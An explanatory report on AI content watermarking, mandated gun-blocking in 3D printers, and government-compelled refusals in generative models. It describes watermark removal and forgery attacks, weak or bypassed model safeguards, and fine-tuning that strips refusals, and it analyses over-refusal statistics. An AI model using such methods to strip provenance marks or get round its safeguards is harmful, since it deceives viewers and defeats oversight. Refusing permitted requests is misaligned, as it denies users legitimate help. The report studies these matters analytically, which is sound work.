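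A watermark's *robustness* is how well it survives editing, copying and deliberate attempts to remove it. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) describes a trade-off between robustness, changing the picture as little as possible, and carrying as much information as possible. All else equal, a watermark that contained an account number would therefore be more fragile or more visible than one that only showed that AI made the picture. This gives providers a technical reason, as well as a privacy reason, to put little information in the watermark.

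Google's own tests found its image watermark very robust to ordinary handling. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the version offered to partners detected 99.72% of marked pictures under worst-case edits, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. The tests covered common changes such as compression, which people make without trying to remove a watermark.

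C2PA metadata, the signed note attached to a file, leaves the picture unchanged and can hold much more detail than a watermark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares it to a passport, which a file can have whether or not AI made it.

But the note is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and Gowal and colleagues observe that metadata often disappears by accident.

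| | Text watermark | Image watermark | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Choice of words | Pixels | Signed note in the file |
| Who can check it | Someone with the key | Someone with the matching detector | Anyone with a C2PA reader |
| Usually survives | Copying and pasting, light editing | Screenshots, re-saving, moderate compression | Copying the unchanged file |
| Often lost through | Rewriting, translation | Heavy editing or compression | Screenshots, re-saving, format conversion |

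The two marks for pictures therefore complement each other. OpenAI uses both and says they reinforce each other, according to InfoQ (2026). In a report on authenticating media, Microsoft also concluded that linking C2PA metadata to an invisible watermark can give relatively high confidence about a file's origin. But many files reach a viewer with only one of the marks, or with a damaged one. Microsoft found 40 combinations of signals that gave lower confidence or no reliable conclusion, The Decoder reported, and recommended that public tools show only high-confidence results.

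### How well deliberate removal works

Someone can hide a picture's origin by making the detector miss the watermark, without erasing it completely. Gowal and colleagues accepted that perfect security is impossible and aimed to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested such defences with a program called UnMarker. It disrupts the patterns where a robust, invisible watermark is likely to be, without any knowledge of the scheme or access to the detector. *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that it worked more than 50% of the time on different AI models, including those with Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. The university also announced that the program can remove "any" AI image watermark, which is a broader claim than that result supports. A method that works a little over half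 the time leaves many watermarks in place, though a determined person can try again with another picture.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, dispute the claim that UnMarker is universal, writing that it fails against schemes that build the watermark into the first step of making a picture. They tested removal on nine watermarking schemes of several types and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August. After removal, detectors read an average of 53% of the hidden bits correctly, when guessing would get 50%, and the pictures still looked good. Google's chatbot Gemini also no longer found the SynthID watermark in any of the 20 marked pictures the team tried.

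The nine-scheme result is the strongest published evidence that removal can work across different watermark designs. The SynthID result is less certain because the sample was only 20 pictures and Gemini is an imperfect way to read the mark.

Journalists had already noticed problems with Gemini's answers. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it about a doctored photograph from the White House that showed a person crying. Gemini first answered that the picture contained markers from Google's AI tools, then gave inconsistent answers. In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) ran a more controlled test. Its staff used Gemini to make a picture of a confused robot, photographed a confused-looking colleague, and prepared a short video of each. They checked the files in separate chats and found that Gemini could mix up the results when one chat contained several files.

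These press tests don't show that the watermark failed, because the journalists got the detector's results through a chatbot, which may have misreported a correct result. On 6 October 2026, Google gave the public access to a website that tests files directly. Rijo reports that the website's documentation gives no accuracy rates, so outsiders still can't say how often the website is wrong.

In April 2026, a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out SynthID's pattern from about 200 pictures made with Gemini, and to be able to weaken the mark in some AI pictures or insert it into others. Google replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", according to AI Directory. Weatherbed's answer in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* was "Kind of, but not really."

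Neither side published an independent test, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*. The two statements can both be true, because a tool could weaken some marks without removing them systematically. In May, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* reported Google's stronger claim that no method of bypassing SynthID works. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Waterloo result, unless Google has since changed the watermark. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported the same month that websites already claimed to remove the mark.

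Keeping detectors private would not have prevented the two academic attacks, because neither needed a detector. Limiting detector use can still slow other attacks. Murdoch could test as many altered banknotes as he liked because Photoshop's detector ran on his own computer, whereas Google's detection website sets daily limits and bans bulk checking.

Removing a watermark can also leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five public removal methods and argues that a method can defeat the watermark detector and still leave forensic evidence. Cao and colleagues likewise built a detector for pictures that their own method had altered. Such traces tell an investigator that someone may have tampered with the picture, but not which AI system made it. Under the EU code, forensic tools for content with missing labels are reserved for specialists, according to the law firm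 PLMJ, so they would give ordinary viewers little direct help.

### False marks on real photographs

A forged watermark can make a real photograph pass as AI-generated, the reverse of the usual problem. Suppose a bystander photographs a police officer beating a protester, and someone adds an AI watermark to a copy before it spreads. The officer's supporters can then tell everyone to check the picture, and the official detector will report that AI made or edited it. This gives viewers a seemingly authoritative reason to reject a real photograph, whereas removing a watermark from an AI image only leaves them without help in identifying it.

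Aloshdenny's claim to insert SynthID's mark into other pictures was therefore more troubling than the claim to weaken it, though it also lacks independent testing. Microsoft's report calls attempts to make real content look artificial, or artificial content look real, "reversal attacks", according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). The report also found that C2PA metadata can be forged, and that devices that sign files locally, without the security of a cloud service, are a weak point. A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular key, so the signed statement can still be false if someone has stolen the key or tampered with the camera.

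Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks are also vulnerable to "spoofing", in which someone produces text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. Someone could use a false mark to accuse a student or journalist of passing off AI writing as their own.

A genuine mark can mislead people too. SynthID marks pictures that an AI tool has edited as well as ones it has created, so if a photographer uses such a tool to remove a speck of dust, a picture of a real event could be marked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same worry about press releases that Claude cleans up or translates. The risk is greatest for translations, because Claude chooses every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

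The best defence against a false mark is evidence from outside the disputed file. The bystander might still have the original photograph, perhaps with the camera's signature, and other witnesses may have filmed the same event. Google's detector website similarly tells users to collect more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

### Models that add no mark

In SynthID-Text, the program that picks each word adds the watermark, and the model's parameters contain no trace of it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control that program, so they can leave the watermark out rather than having to remove it later. Dathathri and colleagues therefore expect watermarking to be hard to enforce for such models.

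A developer can instead build a watermark into the parameters of an image generator, as Meta did with Stable Signature. The model then adds the mark without a separate step, so images carry it when users run the model as they downloaded it. But users have the parameters and can change them. For other designs, the law can require download sites to refuse models that leave out the mark, as California will from 2027. People can still share the files elsewhere.

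Some providers will also ignore the rules. A company in a country outside the EU's practical reach has little to fear from a fine, and a fraudster has a reason to choose its image generator. Even when companies do mark their output, no single detector finds every mark. Google's detection website recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector."

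Printer users had fewer ways to avoid the tracking dots. A colour laser printer needs precisely aligned optics, a light-sensitive drum and special toner, so hardly anyone could build an unmarked one at home. Users had to buy from a small group of manufacturers, most of which had joined the tracing arrangement. But once someone releases an unmarked version of an open-weight model, anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

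The dots also left a large gap, because researchers know of them only on colour laser machines and many counterfeiters used ink-jets. Established companies made the ink-jets too, though, so central banks could later persuade them to add banknote detectors. Regulators have no comparable group to approach about the AI models already stored on people's computers.

### What a detected or missing mark proves

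A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI was involved at some point. It doesn't show how much the AI contributed, who used it or whether the content is misleading. Anthropic adds that someone may have changed the content after Claude processed it, or combined it with other material. RAND went further in 2024 and called a mark more a flag of suspicion than a definitive sign of AI content. That seems to understate the evidence from a long text or an intact picture with a strong signal, but it is a sensible warning against assuming that content is fake because AI was involved.

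Even rare false alarms matter when many people use a detector. Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If every file were unmarked and the detector had the 0.1% false-alarm rate in Google's benchmark, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Google describes such errors as very rare on its public website, but has not given a figure.

A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. The file may have come from a person, a model that doesn't add watermarks, a model released before the watermark was introduced, or a model that did add one that has since been lost. How reassured a viewer should be when no watermark is found depends on who made the files being checked.

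Suppose that 400 of 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-made. Services that add watermarks produced 300 of them, and the detector finds the mark in 270. Of the 730 pictures without a detected mark, 130 are AI-made, or 18%. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 40% to 18%, which is useful evidence but far from proof that the picture is not AI-made.

Now suppose that the 400 AI pictures come from people who want to deceive. Most of them use unmarked models or remove the watermark, so the same detector finds only 40. Of the remaining 960 pictures, 360 are AI-made, or 37.5%. That is barely below the 40% share among all 1,000 pictures, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a clean result. Viewers are most likely to check suspicious political pictures, and the second example may be closer to the truth for those.

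European regulators don't claim that marks will catch everything. The AI Act allows for technical limits, and the code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues requires two marks on pictures because no single technique currently meets all the law's requirements, according to Freshfields. The stated aim is to help people recognise AI content and reduce the risk of deception, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code provides for the Commission's AI Office to review it at least every two years as the technology changes.

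Partial coverage can serve that aim. Many people who share AI pictures don't mean to deceive anyone, so they have no reason to remove a mark. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo, and platforms can label such files automatically. Some careless fraudsters will also leave the mark in place, much as the central banks expected casual counterfeiters to give up when a copier wouldn't reproduce a note. But this benefit depends on viewers understanding that "no watermark detected" doesn't mean "real". If they take it as proof of authenticity, deceptive pictures without a detectable watermark become more convincing than they were before watermarks were introduced.

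## Laws that require 3D printers to refuse gun parts

In 2026 New York and California passed laws to make 3D printers refuse to print guns. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, usually in plastic. Unlike the banknote block, which copier makers and software companies accepted without a statute, these laws make refusal mandatory. Neither law restricts sales yet, because each state first wants experts to determine whether a printer can recognise a gun part.

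### What the two laws require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the technical requirements, and its *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the sales ban. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote California's law, AB 2047, which the governor approved on 26 September. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text.

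The two laws define the blocking technology in nearly the same words. The printer must not start any job until an algorithm has checked the design and determined that it would not produce a gun or another banned part. This is stricter than the banknote controls, which let a copier copy anything it does not recognise as money. If the detector could not read a file, the printer would presumably have to refuse it.

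| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers that build in layers of "resin or similar material" |
| What they must refuse | Guns, major components, unfinished frames or receivers, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or delivers a machine in the state | Manufacturers, and anyone who sells a printer in the state |
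| Who writes the standard | A working group advises and a state agency makes the rules | ASTM International, then the state Department of Justice |
| Library of gun designs | The state agency may build one | None provided for |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |
| Penalties | $5,000 per product for gun industry members, plus injunctions, restitution and private lawsuits | None in the Act |
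| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the department's guidance |

A frame or receiver is the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism, and a conversion device makes a semi-automatic weapon fire like a machine gun. California's definition of a printer, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, leaves out the milling machines that New York covers.

New York's library could include scans of guns that police have seized. If the agency builds the library, it must give access to printer manufacturers, experienced software developers and other experts, and forbid them to pass the designs on. California protects people from civil liability when they distribute gun designs solely to develop or test a detector, so a private group could build a similar library there.

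New York's $5,000 penalty applies only to members of the gun industry, so it may not apply to a company that makes ordinary 3D printers. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop such a company's sales. California's Act has no penalty of its own. It also doesn't exempt licensed gun manufacturers, though the Department of Justice may add that exemption.

California's law regulates only sales, so people can keep using printers they own. But the final text has no exemption for second-hand printers, so once the ban starts, selling an old printer without a detector would apparently be illegal. Some press reports, including *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026), nevertheless described the law as exempting existing machines.

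### The conditions that come first

New York's working group has to include experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security and firearms regulation. The state has 90 days from the signing to convene it, the group then has a year to make recommendations, and the agency has nine more months to issue rules. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the sales ban starts in about May 2029. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the agency does not have to issue any rules until the group decides that it is.

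California relies on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for many industries. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. The department must publish its own requirements only if that standard shows that blocking is feasible. It then has two years to do so, and its requirements may differ from ASTM's. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

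The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's June analysis, *AB 2047* (2026), reports that ASTM was expected to publish a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, California's sales ban could start as late as mid-2031.

### How a printer could recognise a gun part

A design often begins as an STL file, which describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer divides the shape into thin layers and produces a file of geometric code, the instructions for moving the printer's nozzle. Neither file needs to include what the object is for or what someone will attach to it later.

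The simplest detector would compare each file with a list of known gun designs. An exact comparison is easy to defeat, because moving a single triangle in the model produces a different file. A useful detector therefore has to measure how similar two shapes are. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a possible method that analyses a design's shape, dimensions and structural features and rejects anything that closely resembles a gun part. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

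The developer then has to decide how closely a design must resemble a gun part before the printer refuses it. Small alterations can get a gun part past a detector that requires a near-perfect match, but a detector that accepts a loose match also blocks lawful objects with a similar shape. The trade publication Fabbaloo asked how a detector could distinguish a gun barrel from a tube (*California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, 2026). Its editor gave the example of a model hand drill, which somewhat resembles a gun (Stevenson, *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, 2026). If the detector allows the drill, gun designers could imitate its shape to avoid being blocked.

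For some gun parts, Fabbaloo went too far in concluding that reliable detection is effectively impossible because what matters is a part's purpose and not its geometry. A receiver has to fit particular triggers, pins and magazines, so it may combine dimensions that few innocent objects share. A plain tube has no such combination, and its shape doesn't show whether someone wants it for a gun or a garden hose.

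Users can also divide a design into pieces and join them after printing, or print a shape and later cut it down. A detector that examines one job at a time might flag none of these jobs. Blocking every fragment of a gun part would catch more of these attempts, but small fragments resemble a wider range of lawful objects than whole parts do.

Gun parts carry no signal like the one central banks put in banknotes for detectors to find, so a printer has to identify them by their shape.

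Even a low error rate could produce far more false refusals than correct ones, because most people never print a gun. Suppose people send 10 million designs to their printers and 100 of them are gun parts. A detector that catches 90% of gun parts and wrongly refuses 0.1% of lawful designs would block 90 gun parts and about 10,000 lawful objects, so more than 99% of its refusals would be false.

Nobody in the legislative debate seems to have offered measured error rates to replace these invented ones. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells geometric search, told the Associated Press that the technique "is ready to be applied to this problem". But his company would profit from the laws, and finding similar shapes in a catalogue is easier than stopping people who alter a shape to avoid detection. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety found no existing performance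 standards for gun-design detectors and expected "some number" of false positives and false negatives.

### The case for blocking at the printer

Supporters argue that existing laws act too late. California already prohibits anyone except a licensed manufacturer from making a gun with a 3D printer, but police usually learn of a violation only after the gun exists. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2026) quotes campaigner Sharon Genkin as saying that blocking print jobs would mean "shifting from reacting to gun violence to preventing it".

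The main statistics concern ghost guns, which are privately made and have no serial number for police to trace. In 2017 police referred about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities, according to ABC News, and by 2023 the yearly total was almost 27,500. The Justice Department report behind these figures did not include a count of those made on 3D printers. People also assemble ghost guns from kits or cut them on milling machines, so the rise can't show how much crime a printer block would prevent.

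California's figures have the same limitation. Police there recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of reported crime guns. By 2023, recoveries had fallen 23%. California tightened its rules on gun kits and unfinished parts in 2022, which may explain some of the fall. Supporters can reply that people who can no longer buy kits will turn to printers, and Everytown's *Leading the Way* calls printed guns "the next wave of the ghost gun crisis".

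Bauer-Kahan cited a finding by Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. This figure is more relevant than the ghost-gun totals because it covers only printed guns, but the number recovered in 2024 could still be small if few were recovered in 2020.

Bauer-Kahan also cited a raid in Santa Rosa, where police seized three 3D printers and 167 firearms. But 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers. A gun printed at home normally has no serial number to remove, so most of them probably came from a factory. A San Jose case is better evidence, because investigators found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a teenager's bedroom. Police believe the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used a printed gun.

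The strongest argument for the laws is that a detector that recognised only the most widely shared gun files and simple variations could still stop someone who downloads a popular design and prints it unchanged. That person is the nearest equivalent of the office worker who copies a $20 note. The benefit may be smaller than it was for banknotes, because making a working gun takes much longer than copying a note, and someone prepared to do it may also be prepared to look for a way around the block.

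The Association of 3D Printing backs the legislation in both states, but its chair, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

### Objections and amendments

A coalition of technology and civil rights groups argued to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that detectors would block simple shapes, toys and film props while missing altered guns. It added that people can build their own printers from common components. A law on printer sales does little about these homemade machines.

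The coalition also warned of surveillance. It argued that 3D printers are too limited to compare designs with a large library, so manufacturers would have to send every print job, including those for medical devices and protest equipment, to a server. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) likewise calls New York's law a mandate for "surveillance and censorship".

Neither law requires a printer to send designs to a server or report its user. The slicer often runs on an ordinary computer, which could probably compare designs with a downloaded library. So the coalition overstated its case by calling cloud software the only feasible method. But manufacturers might still choose the cloud, since it makes the library easier to update and harder to steal. California's Act doesn't limit what they could then do with customers' designs.

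If the slicer checked designs, the printer would have to reject code from every other slicer, or users could avoid the detector by switching programs. Many hobbyists use open-source slicers and replace their printers' firmware, the built-in software that controls the machine. A detector in the firmware would let them keep their slicer, but they could remove the detector by installing other firmware. In 2004, Murdoch and Laurie pointed out the same conflict between open-source software and a sealed banknote detector.

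An early version of AB 2047 would have made this conflict more serious by making it a misdemeanor to disable or circumvent the detector. EFF argued that this would effectively criminalise third-party open-source firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The Senate committee's staff replied that hobbyists were unlikely to be prosecuted, because the crime required intent to manufacture firearms. That answers part of the objection, but a hobbyist might still hesitate to install firmware whose legality depended on proof of intent.

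Legislators changed the bill several times, as the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. The May version let the state approve designs compatible with open-source software if they were as effective and as hard to defeat as the alternatives. It also told the state to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. By June the bill no longer required the controls to defeat a "technically skilled user", only to substantially reduce foreseeable attempts at evasion. EFF complained in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) that the Assembly's amendments had made the bill more confusing without addressing privacy, speech or consumer rights.

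In July, the Senate removed the provision that made circumvention a crime. In August, it replaced most of the remaining bill with the plan to wait for ASTM, and removed civil penalties of up to $25,000 and the state's list of approved printers. Fabbaloo speculated that senators doubted the technology but didn't want to vote against a gun-control bill, so they left the decision to ASTM.

The rewrite answered the complaint that California was ordering companies to install something that might not exist. But it also removed some protections for lawful users. It dropped the duty to set acceptable error rates and the exemptions for many industrial printers and for private sales of older machines. The Department of Justice can restore these protections in its regulations, but it doesn't have to.

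Makers in New York also object that the state's law covers machines that cut material as well as those that add it. An open-source advocate quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law* protested in March that "we don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal". The law's final definition appears to include computer-controlled lathes, but the law doesn't require them to contact a server.

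### What would show that the refusal works

ASTM or New York's working group could settle much of the dispute by publishing a test of a working detector. The test should include gun designs that the detector's developers have never seen, along with altered and divided versions. It should also include lawful objects that resemble gun parts, such as tubes, drill housings and film props, because almost any detector would look accurate on figurines and phone stands.

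Test results should separate unchanged downloads from designs altered to avoid detection. A detector that blocked 99% of unchanged files but only 20% of altered ones could discourage casual users but would do little against a trafficker. Independent testers should attempt the alterations, since a developer is likely to test mainly the tricks it has already prepared for.

The average rate of false refusals is not enough either. At 0.1%, someone who prints one object a week would get a false refusal about once every 19 years, while a workshop that prints 100 parts a day would get one about every ten days. The errors would also cluster, because a detector that mistakes a particular pipe fitting for a gun barrel will probably refuse that fitting every time. A company that makes the fitting needs a quick way to get it approved, and the test should measure how long approval takes.

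Testers should also run the detector on an ordinary home printer and computer with no internet connection. If it works there, manufacturers don't need to collect their customers' designs. If it needs a server, regulators would have to decide who may see the designs and how long a company may keep them.

ASTM could publish a standard without any of this evidence, by defining terms and describing how to test a detector before any product has passed the test. Such a standard should not trigger California's sales ban, because the law also requires it to demonstrate feasibility. But the law doesn't define feasibility or set a maximum error rate, so the Department of Justice will have to decide how many lawful prints a workable detector may refuse.

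## Compelled refusals in generative models

A 3D printer that blocks guns only has to recognise gun parts, but a generative model can receive a request about almost anything. A government that wants models to refuse some requests must therefore decide which ones, and how much of that decision to leave to the company. Governments have made very different choices, though news reports often call all the resulting rules bans.

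### What governments demand

| Form | What the government demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful output | Nobody it covers may use AI to make the material | EU ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people without consent |
| Duty to take precautions | The company must install reasonable safeguards | EU duty on providers of image generators |
| Prescribed refusal | The model must refuse specified kinds of request | China's standard for generative AI services |
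| Pressure before release | The company must satisfy officials, without a published rule | US dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 |

**The EU's ban and its duty of precaution** have applied since 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), one new prohibition covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

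The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats users and providers differently. Professional users break the law if they use any AI system to make this material, however good its safeguards are, but not if they use a poorly protected system for something lawful. The rule for users bans an output and doesn't require anyone to build refusals into a system.

A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. If the system has another purpose but could foreseeably make the material, the provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, data cleaning and filters as options but requires none of them. An image generator that had never learned to draw naked bodies might comply without refusing any requests.

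**China specifies which questions generative AI services must refuse.** The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires services to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all others. Its list of 31 risks includes violence, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also harming the national image and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

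The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, so companies formally don't have to follow it. But China requires some public AI services to pass a security assessment, and an earlier version of the standard, TC260-003, set out the criteria for it, according to SESEC, a European project that reports on Chinese standards. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China therefore has a strong reason to comply, so the refusals in the standard are compelled in practice. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the standard. The English translation's editors doubt that officials can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

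US officials put pressure on Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) dates the models' return to 1 July.

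On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and announced that this was at the government's request. The wider launch came after the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress is a think tank that often opposes the administration, but its account of the release quotes OpenAI's own statements.

None of these steps specified what a model must refuse. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the export controls apparently followed a warning from Amazon that users could get around Fable's safeguards. It also reports that officials had no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. If that is right, the government penalised a company because its model's refusals were too weak, without specifying how strong they had to be. The administration still had not published its framework in October, so other companies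 had to guess what was required, and a cautious one might make its models refuse more than officials wanted.

### How a model refuses

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with suitable answers, some of which are refusals. They also reward it for answers that people, or another AI model, rate highly. Both kinds of training adjust the model's parameters until a refusal becomes the most likely response to certain kinds of request.

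A generative model's refusals come from a tendency rather than a list of forbidden questions, so it can refuse a request worded in a way it has never seen. It can also refuse a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one, such as how to kill a frozen program.

A *classifier* is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts text or pictures into categories. One classifier can check the user's request before it reaches the main model, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. Each produces a score, and the company chooses the score at which to block. This choice involves the same trade-off between missed targets and false refusals as in a gun-part detector. The company can improve a classifier without retraining the main model, so it can respond quickly when users find a way around the classifier.

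Under the Chinese standard, services should check users' requests with keywords, classifiers or other means. Its reference methods include a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates weekly. Services must also warn users that they will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy information. A refusal can therefore have consequences for the user, whereas a copier that refuses to copy a banknote keeps no record of who tried.

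Developers can also remove material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The result isn't strictly a refusal, because the model may still try to answer, though it answers badly.

### What survives when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights, which are the main part of its parameters, makes it an open-weight model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers then lose control of the model. How much protection remains depends on where each safeguard is.

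| Safeguard | Where it is | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the parameters | Works until someone retrains the model to drop it |
| Classifiers | In separate software | Users can leave them out |
| Removal from training data | In what the model never learned | Lasts until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Monitoring and account suspension | On the company's servers | Gone for anyone who runs the model at home |

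Refusal training is fragile because it leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can undo the refusals at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

Knowledge left out of training is harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information included in the request, for example through a search tool. The leading open-weight models are also far larger and may be better at working out what is missing.

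EU law takes some account of this problem. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. The provider's duty to take precautions covers only outcomes that can be reached without "significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't specify whether a short round of retraining counts as significant, and the answer will largely determine what developers of open-weight image generators have to do.

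### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

The Chinese company Moonshot tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model that it launched in October 2026. It published the weights in early November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice exercises but kept the model's general coding skills.

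Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw requires much the same knowledge as finding and fixing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming.

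Even the weaker Kimi K3 had worried governments. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes that test AI models, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. TechInformed reports that the evaluators thought a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

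Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model. Data removal seems to have kept Moonshot from setting a new record among open-weight models, but not from releasing a model much better at hacking than its last one.

### The thresholds in the Chinese standard

The main text of the Chinese standard requires chatbots to refuse forbidden questions, and separately requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of the 31 risks. An appendix of reference methods for assessing a service sets the refusal rates at no less than 95% for forbidden questions and no more than 5% for permitted ones. Press and legal summaries often report these rates as requirements.

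The company prepares two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse every question in one bank and answer every question in the other. Testers then draw at least 300 questions from each bank and count the refusals by hand.

Now suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are forbidden. If the model only just meets both thresholds, it gives

100 × 95% = 95 correct refusals

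and

999,900 × 5% = 49,995 false refusals.

Only about one refusal in 527 would be correct because forbidden requests are so rare, as with gun parts. Five forbidden requests would still get an answer.

This calculation probably overstates false refusals in everyday use, because many of the permitted questions in the test will resemble forbidden ones. They have to cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, along with subjects such as gender and health. Most users want help with ordinary tasks, such as writing an email or finding a recipe.

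Suppose that 1% of the permitted requests are as difficult as the test questions and the model refuses 5% of those, but it refuses only 0.01% of the rest. The number of false refusals is then

9,999 × 5% + 989,901 × 0.01% ≈ 599.

False refusals fall by a factor of about 83 but still outnumber correct ones six to one. Most of them would affect people who often ask about sensitive subjects, such as historians.

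The other threshold may make the model look better at refusing than it is. The question banks contain only the forbidden requests that the company thought of, while someone who wants a forbidden answer will disguise the question. The company could also tune its model to the banks, since it writes them.

A test of 300 questions is too small to measure low error rates. A model that wrongly refuses none of them could still have a false-refusal rate of up to about 1%, the usual 95% upper bound when no errors are observed. A service that receives a million permitted requests could therefore wrongly refuse anywhere from none to about 10,000 of them.

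### What tests of safeguards have found

Better measurements come from real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. A newer version described by Anthropic in January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

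At those rates, a million harmless requests would lead to about 3,800 and 500 false refusals, respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable with China's 5%, because Anthropic measured ordinary traffic and its classifiers covered a much narrower range of subjects. They do show that a narrow target makes a low error rate possible.

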